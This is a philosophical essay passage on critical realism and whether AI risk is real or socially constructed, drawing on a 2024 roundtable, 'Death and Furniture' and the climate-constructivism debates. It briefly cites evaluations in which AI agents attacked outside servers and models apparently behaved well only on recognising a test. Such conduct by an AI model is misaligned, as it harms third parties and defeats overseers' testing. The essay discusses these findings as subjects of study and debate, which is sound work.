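Some people probably are arguing for that reason. A security tester takes "AI risk is a social construct" to mean that the break-in in the log never happened, and a sociologist takes "the risk is real" to mean that nobody chose what to count as a break-in. Both could accept all three premises and stop arguing, at least about this. But they never disagreed much. Bareis and colleagues, for example, need little persuading that the world constrains what AI can become.

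A strong constructivist will not accept the first premise as a statement about anything beyond social processes. Critical realism offers this person more a correction than a synthesis, because it keeps the claim that knowledge is social, which most realists would grant anyway, and drops the claim that made the constructivism strong. A realist who thinks that test scores need no interpretation also has to give up that view.

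Much of the disagreement about AI isn't between realists and constructivists. Torres and Yudkowsky both treat whether an AGI could kill everyone as a question of fact, and they give different answers. Thorstad and Tarsney disagree about how much follows from instrumental convergence, and neither thinks the answer depends on what people say. Other people might agree about every fact and disagree about what would be bad, as Torres does with those who want to fill space with digital people. Bhaskar's distinction has some use because it can help such people see what they disagree about. For example, a critic who has been arguing about donors may notice that the argument now has to be about machines.

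The first two premises also don't favour either side on the facts. "Advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe" and "advanced AI almost certainly won't" are both claims that particular people have made, using inherited ideas and methods, about something that doesn't depend on those claims. Only the third premise concerns choosing between the two claims.

### Six critical realists on how to choose

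Critical realists have written less about this premise, judgemental rationality, than about the other two. *Roundtable* (Isaksen, Vandenberghe and colleagues, 2024) is the transcript of an online discussion among six of them that June, and several acknowledge the gap. Jamie Morgan calls it the aspect of critical realism that gets the least attention. Ruth Groff says judgemental rationality was "really just an assertion" when Bhaskar introduced it.

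Morgan thinks the lack of attention has a simple cause. People who accept that the world resists their mistakes easily assume that they can tell better theories from worse ones, without noticing that this is a further claim. A locked box may contain a definite number of coins, but two people who can't open, weigh or shake it have no good reason to prefer one guess to the other. In this example, realism is true of the box even though judgemental rationality fails.

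According to Groff, Bhaskar's target was Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), or at least what many readers took from it. They thought scientists change theories much as someone looking at an ambiguous drawing sees two faces and then a candlestick, without having learned anything. Bhaskar replied that rival theories overlap enough for people to argue about which is better. Groff reads this reply as claiming both that rational choice between theories is possible in principle and that it happens in practice. She thinks people have to check the second claim for each science, and she suspects that biochemistry may do better than political science.

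The argument about AI needs at least the claim about principle. But an outsider deciding whether to trust AI safety research needs to know what happens in practice in that field, and Bhaskar can't help with this. *Lessons from a Chimp*, which complains that a small, close-knit group runs most studies of scheming, is better evidence on the point than anything in *A Realist Theory of Science*.

Groff's own criterion is scope. The better theory explains what its rival explains and more, and shows why the rival falls short where it does. Newton's theory of gravity is a clear example from outside the roundtable. Kepler had said that planets move in ellipses. Newton's theory explains why they nearly do, and also that they depart slightly from the ellipses because they pull on each other.

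A constructivist might try to use the same criterion. Groff says that the winning theory also explains how its rival came about, and genealogists can claim to explain how people came to believe in AI risk. But a history of donors and forums doesn't explain what the theory that AI systems are dangerous is supposed to explain, such as why agents in a test attacked another company's servers. The two accounts mostly explain different things, and each will look more powerful to readers who care about what it explains.

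In Bhaskar's scheme for scientific discovery, investigators describe a pattern, think of mechanisms that could produce it, eliminate those that can't account for the evidence, identify the one at work, and later correct their account of it. Leigh Price thinks judgemental rationality comes in when they eliminate mechanisms and again when they correct their account. AISI's researchers did something like the elimination step when they ruled out an honest mistake as the explanation for what Mythos 5 did.

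A proposed mechanism is harder to eliminate if other causes can mask its effects. In Price's example, a pause in global warming doesn't refute the greenhouse effect, because dust from volcanoes may have been reflecting sunlight. That explanation is acceptable because people can measure the dust. If they looked and found none, defenders of the theory would need another explanation, and after enough such failures there would be good reason to doubt the theory. The same standard applies to the claim that a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

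Frédéric Vandenberghe starts from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who connected truth with the agreement people would reach in an unlimited and rational discussion. Vandenberghe adds what he calls a realist correction, that agreement among scientists doesn't make a claim true. If things go well, they agree because the evidence points to the truth. Price disagrees with this way of framing judgemental rationality, though she says there is no time to explain why. By Vandenberghe's reasoning, the signatures on the open letters of 2023 are evidence of danger only so far as something about the machines led people to sign.

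Vandenberghe also wants values among the criteria, which led to the sharpest exchange of the day. Rom Harré, a philosopher whose work on causal powers Bhaskar built on, did not think social structures were real entities. Vandenberghe said Harré's theory was fine for social psychology but insufficient from a political and critical point of view. Groff called that a slippery slope. She argued that if different theories are true for people with different politics, everyone ends up with the science they wanted. She would tell Harré that a broader theory explains both what his theory gets right and what its limits are. Later Vandenberghe asked why people like himself dislike rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by individuals' calculations of what serves their goals. He gave several reasons, mainly that it doesn't help anyone think about human flourishing. Groff said her first reaction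 had been "because it's not true".

Vandenberghe insisted that he and Groff mostly agreed, and that social theory needs both kinds of criteria. Perhaps it needs both for deciding what to study or which truths to emphasise. But Groff is surely right when the question is whether an AI system can do something. A critic who rejects claims about extinction because technology companies benefit from them makes the mistake Groff attributes to Vandenberghe, and so does a campaigner who accepts them because they might lead to regulation.

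Dorothea Schoppek was uneasy about the search for criteria. She argued that choosing between bodies of knowledge exercises power, because the choice has political effects. If the climate crisis comes from bad investments, governments can fix it without changing much else, but if it comes from capitalism, they can't. She therefore wanted to know who the judges are and where they learned to judge. She ended the discussion by saying that "greater explanatory power" only shifts the problem, since somebody has to decide which explanation is better. Price answered that the criteria depend on what an inquiry is for. Robert Isaksen, the host, added that Bhaskar's own criteria mention "significance" in four ways, and that people from different schools will find different things significant.

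Schoppek's objection is serious, but people who start with very different beliefs can sometimes come to agree. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that a model tends to attack outsiders when its task is impossible, and another thinks there is a 1% chance. Researchers then run three independent tests, and each gives a result that is 20 times likelier if the model has the tendency than if it doesn't. If both people update by the rules of probability, the first ends up more than 99.9% confident that the model has the tendency, and the second about 99% confident.

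| Results so far | Started at 50% | Started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% |
| One | 95% | 17% |
| Two | 99.8% | 80% |
| Three | 99.99% | 99% |

The figures are invented, and the convergence depends on both people accepting the factor of 20. Someone who thinks the test scenario would have produced the same result in any model will put the factor at 1 and never change their estimate. The two then disagree about the test, which a control experiment might settle. The choice of judges still matters because they decide which experiments to run, but it affects the answer less if outsiders can repeat the tests and propose their own controls.

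There is no similar run of results for the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Morgan says that if critical realists need a working version of judgemental rationality anywhere, they need it for the future. Schoppek thinks they can identify some structures that are likely to keep having effects for a while, but can't really say anything about the distant future. She also points out that a researcher who calls one scenario likely makes people more confident in it and less confident in the alternatives. So the third premise seems true of many claims about what existing models can do, but seems to have almost no content for long-range forecasts. Critical realists tend to state it as a general truth about knowledge, but it needs separate support for each kind of claim.

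### Reaching the object only through descriptions

One objection to the distinction is that nobody can separate transitive objects from intransitive ones. An investigator reaches an intransitive object only through theories, instruments and words, which are all transitive, and can't examine the object without them.

*Death and Furniture* (Edwards, Ashmore and Potter, 1995) collects some attempts to draw a line between what is real and what people construct. On the philosopher Richard Rorty's reading, the novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco groups quarks with rocks and trees as physical objects. Rob Kling, who studies technology, classes the word "quark" as a linguistic construct, and guns and roses as physical objects whose capabilities don't all come from talk. The sociologist Harry Collins seems to group guns and tables with language and science, because people made them, and leaves only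 things like roses and rocks on the other side. Kling would count an AI model as a physical object, while Collins would count it as culture.

A critical realist can answer that all of these people were sorting things into two lists, whereas Bhaskar's distinction separates what an inquiry uses from what it is about. An AI model can be either. Also, a thing we can reach only through descriptions need not be a description itself. Someone may know a relative only through letters, for example, but the relative exists apart from them.

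Some opponents go further and say that science makes the realities it describes. Maarten Derksen and Jill Morawski recommended this "performative" outlook in a debate about why so many psychology experiments fail when other researchers repeat them. Robert Archer (2024), in *Critical realism, psychology, and the crisis of replication*, replies that people do create experiments, but that in doing so they intervene in a reality that already existed. He accuses Derksen and Morawski of the epistemic fallacy, but the charge won't persuade them because they doubt the distinction that defines the fallacy. His better argument is that the technologies science does produce have an existence of their own afterwards.

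The objection is partly right. If a model misbehaves in 29% of runs, nobody can divide the 29% into a share that comes from the model and a share that comes from the scenario and the scoring. But researchers can change one thing at a time. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, differed only because of the scoring rule. This method never isolates the object, but it can show that a particular result depends heavily on how people obtained it.

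### Hitting the table

In *Death and Furniture*, Edwards and colleagues describe two ways realists try to end an argument. The furniture is the table that a realist thumps to show that some things are plainly there. Death stands for the Holocaust and other horrors, which the realist says only a fool or a scoundrel would call constructions. Edwards and colleagues count both Bhaskar and the psychologist Hans Eysenck as realists, at opposite ends of the political spectrum.

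"Death and Furniture" points out that a realist who thumps a table in a seminar is making an argument. The realist's hand touches only a small part of the tabletop, and the audience has to take that part for the whole table, this table for all tables, and one person's experience for everybody's. A physicist might add that nothing in the table is solid at a small enough scale. The paper calls this the realist's dilemma, because presenting a piece of the world that is supposed to be free of representation already represents it.

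Both moves are common in arguments about AI. "Tell that to Hugging Face" works like thumping a table to prove it is real, as does the remark that a virus can infect people who have no word for it. Edwards and colleagues also describe a version of the Death argument in which relativism itself leads to disaster, because people who doubt reality drop their guard. The claim that treating AI risk as a construct will get everybody killed is an example.

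That doesn't make these appeals false. A person who shouts "fire" is using words to affect an audience, and there may still be a fire. Bhaskar's argument also isn't much like a thump on the table. He argues for an object in steps that people can dispute, as Duindam did, rather than asking anyone to accept it because it is obvious.

Edwards and colleagues deny less than a realist might expect. They say that nobody in the debate denies that people get killed, and they reject the idea that relativists must treat all views as equally valid. They even say that whatever is simply real will survive scrutiny, "if that means anything". Their disagreement with Bhaskar is clearest where they write that "Reality can only ever be reality-as-known" and conclude that inquiry produces reality. Inquiry does produce reality-as-known, which just means what people have found out. But the conclusion about reality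 follows only if the two are the same, which is the point in dispute.

In "Death and Furniture", Edwards, Ashmore and Potter admit that the debate is at an impasse, in which realists can't avoid representing reality and relativists can't avoid arguing. They think the impasse suits the relativist better, because relativism can be a form of scepticism that makes no positive claim. They don't dwell on the drawback, which is that a relativist who makes no positive claim isn't denying that a model can break into a network, and so isn't offering an alternative to the view that it can.

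The paper is most convincing on how people use appeals to reality. People who say "face the facts" or "you can't change market forces" often want to end the discussion. The claim that AGI is coming whatever anyone does also ends discussion, although it is a prediction about what people will choose to build. Realists have a particular reason to object to this claim, because it treats a possibility as something that already exists.

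### The same causes for true and false beliefs

The sociologist David Bloor argued in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Many had previously looked for social causes only when scientists were wrong, as though correct beliefs needed no explanation. If Bloor is right, schooling, careers and loyalties help explain both why some people believe in AI risk and why others don't. A constructivist can then ask whether the causal powers of AI systems explain anything more about these beliefs. If they don't, the "good reasons" in the third premise look like one more social cause.

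Constructivism is compatible with realism when it is treated as a rule of method. A reply by the climate scientist Schneider (2001) to a constructivist account of his field includes a clear statement of the rule. Under this rule, a constructivist takes no position on whether a claim is true and investigates why people believe it. According to the same passage, a social decree about whether the planet is warming would not change its temperature. A sociologist who has agreed not to ask whether AI systems are dangerous can't later report having found that they aren't, or that whether they are dangerous has no effect on what people believe.

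"The same kinds of cause" can also include contact with the object itself. Tycho and Kepler both looked at the sun, and its light helped cause Tycho's false belief as well as Kepler's true one. A well-founded belief differs from other beliefs in how it would have changed if the object had been different.

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Other scientists soon reported seeing them too. Röntgen had discovered X-rays only eight years earlier, and belief in the two kinds of ray had much the same causes: trained observers, respected laboratories and some ambition. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays out. The readings stayed the same, whereas a photographic plate stays blank if somebody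 removes the source of X-rays.

Ashmore has written about this episode, and a relativist can fairly ask why anyone should take Wood's word for what happened in a dark room. But other physicists could build the apparatus and test it themselves, and their results did not support the existence of N-rays. Bloor's rule allows us to explain that difference, as long as the explanation may mention the prism. A similar test for AI would give believers and sceptics the records of two models, one of which researchers had secretly altered to make it harmless, and check whether either group could tell them apart.

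### What the scheme adds to ordinary fallibilism

Many realists who have never read Bhaskar think that the world is independent of our theories, that all theories are human products that may be wrong, and that evidence can favour one theory over another. They might reasonably say that critical realism renames what they already believed.

Some people sympathetic to Bhaskar would still drop his transcendental arguments. The psychologist Brian Haig recommends that psychologists attracted to critical realism instead adopt a version by the philosopher Tuukka Kaidesoja, which defends realism by the ordinary methods of science. Archer objects that Kaidesoja wrongly ties transcendental arguments to Kant's idealism. In Archer's view, Bhaskar's arguments begin from premises known through experience, such as that scientists do experiments, and infer what makes those practices possible using the same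 fallible kind of inference that scientists use. This is a good defence against the charge of dogmatism, but it leaves less for the transcendental arguments to add, because such an inference is close to what Haig wanted to use instead. Archer still objects that inference to the best explanation doesn't by itself provide an account of what causes are.

The encyclopedia entry *Critical realism in geography* (2015) lists both fallibilism and a distinctive way of understanding causation that suits irregular behaviour. The view of causation answers the objection better. A fallibilist could accept all three premises and still agree with Hume that causes are regular patterns of events. That person would have trouble with a model that is able to attack someone but never has, while someone who accepts Bhaskar's account of powers, tendencies and open systems would know what to ask about it. This account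 isn't unique to Bhaskar either, since other philosophers have developed similar accounts of powers and Groff describes his realism as a kind of Aristotelianism.

The objection therefore refutes any claim that the three premises are original or that only critical realists can reconcile realism with the social production of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the premises are false. The terms "transitive" and "intransitive" may still be worth learning for people who keep confusing theories with the things they describe.

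### The dispute over nature and climate

Geographers and environmentalists had a very similar argument in the 1990s. Some scholars said that what people call nature owes a great deal to human ideas, and radical ecologists heard this as an attack on what they were trying to protect. *The 'Nature' Wars* describes one book whose fifteen contributors wanted to get beyond a naive realist picture of nature, and a hostile 1995 collection, edited by Michael Soulé and Gary Lease, that appealed to Western science for support. The word "constructed" caused some of the trouble. *Future culture* points out that writers who called nature constructed could be referring to the concept of nature as the opposite of culture, the social production of knowledge, or the physical changes people make to the landscape, and that they often conflated these. "AI is constructed" is ambiguous in much the same way.

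The geographer James Proctor turned to critical realism in 1998 in response to a controversy about wilderness. He wanted a position that broadly agreed with social constructivism without leading to strong relativism. According to his own summary in *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, he found two. Critical realists vigorously reject strong relativism, while pragmatists think relativism is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Proctor concluded that each position captures something true about nature, generally at different scales, and that they work better together than alone, in "a sort of tense complementarity". So although he was sympathetic to critical realism, he did not think it was enough by itself. In a 2001 essay, he still described an impasse between realists and constructivists, and he suggested accepting both positions as a paradox.

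In *The Construction of Global Warming and the Politics of Science* (2001), David Demeritt argued that politics enters climate science early, through choices about what to model. He drew on the history of controversies over climate models and a year and a half of working alongside climate scientists in Canada. Scientists had treated climate change as a global problem that follows from the physical properties of greenhouse gases, which are the same everywhere, so a tonne of carbon dioxide from a poor family's stove is equivalent to a tonne from a private jet. The physics is correct, but it leaves out who emits the gas and why, which matters in deciding who should cut emissions. Testers make a similar choice when they measure the danger of an AI model without considering who will use it and for what.

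Demeritt borrowed from the philosopher Ian Hacking a distinction between two uses of "constructed". The word can be used to refute a claim, by saying that scientists believe it for social reasons and not because it is true, or to unmask the choices behind a claim without denying it. American opponents of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, tried refutation. One wrote that scientists had "a financial stake in adopting an alarmist attitude". Demeritt thought the way to answer them was to reject their assumption that knowledge has to be free of social influence to be any good. Defenders of climate science who shared that assumption had to claim that scientists have no careers or funders, which nobody believes.

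People who dismiss AI risk by pointing to the donors behind the concern use the same form of argument as climate sceptics did, which is an uncomfortable parallel for them. But it took evidence about the climate to refute the sceptics.

Demeritt, a constructivist, comes close to accepting Bhaskar's first two premises, but he took his position from Donna Haraway and Bruno Latour, and he counted realist theories of knowledge among the views that constructionism challenges. He and Schneider, a climate scientist, found some common ground without using critical realism. When Schneider replied to him, Demeritt wrote in *Science and the Understanding of Science* (2001) that he didn't agree with everything but was pleased that they both wanted more open public discussion.

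Proctor's settlement did not end the argument. Demeritt (2002) reported strident objections from critics who thought that constructionists failed to take the physical reality of nature seriously. Crist (2004), in *Against the Social Construction of Nature and Wilderness*, called the application of constructivism to nature intellectually and politically objectionable, and complained that constructivists never analyse their own rhetoric. Evanoff, in *Reconciling Realism and Constructivism in Environmental Ethics*, proposed another settlement, in which an objective world constrains ideas that vary between cultures.

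Instead, the argument moved to other questions. Demeritt had already called the debates about social construction "sterile" in 2001. Demeritt (2006), in *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, starts from the old quarrel over whether global warming is real, then asks how anyone can justify political action when scientific knowledge is bound to be partial and uncertain. Looking back at the 2001 article, Hulme (2022), in *‘Classics in human geography’*, says that the world still grapples with the construction of climate change that Demeritt described. Over the same years, there came to be much less doubt that human activity was warming the planet, mainly because of measurement. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called the human influence unequivocal. Philosophers helped show that a person can accept that finding and still ask who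 chose the models.

If the argument about AI follows the same course, people will stop asking whether the risk is real or constructed before they agree on how large it is. Measurement may help less than it did with the climate, because developers replace AI models every few months, whereas temperature records go back well over a century and carbon dioxide absorbs heat the same way now as it did when they began. Claiming that the planet is cooling also doesn't change its temperature, but a large enough body of text that describes AI systems as treacherous may make the next models slightly more treacherous. The two sides in this dispute could therefore be adding to the evidence while they argue about it.
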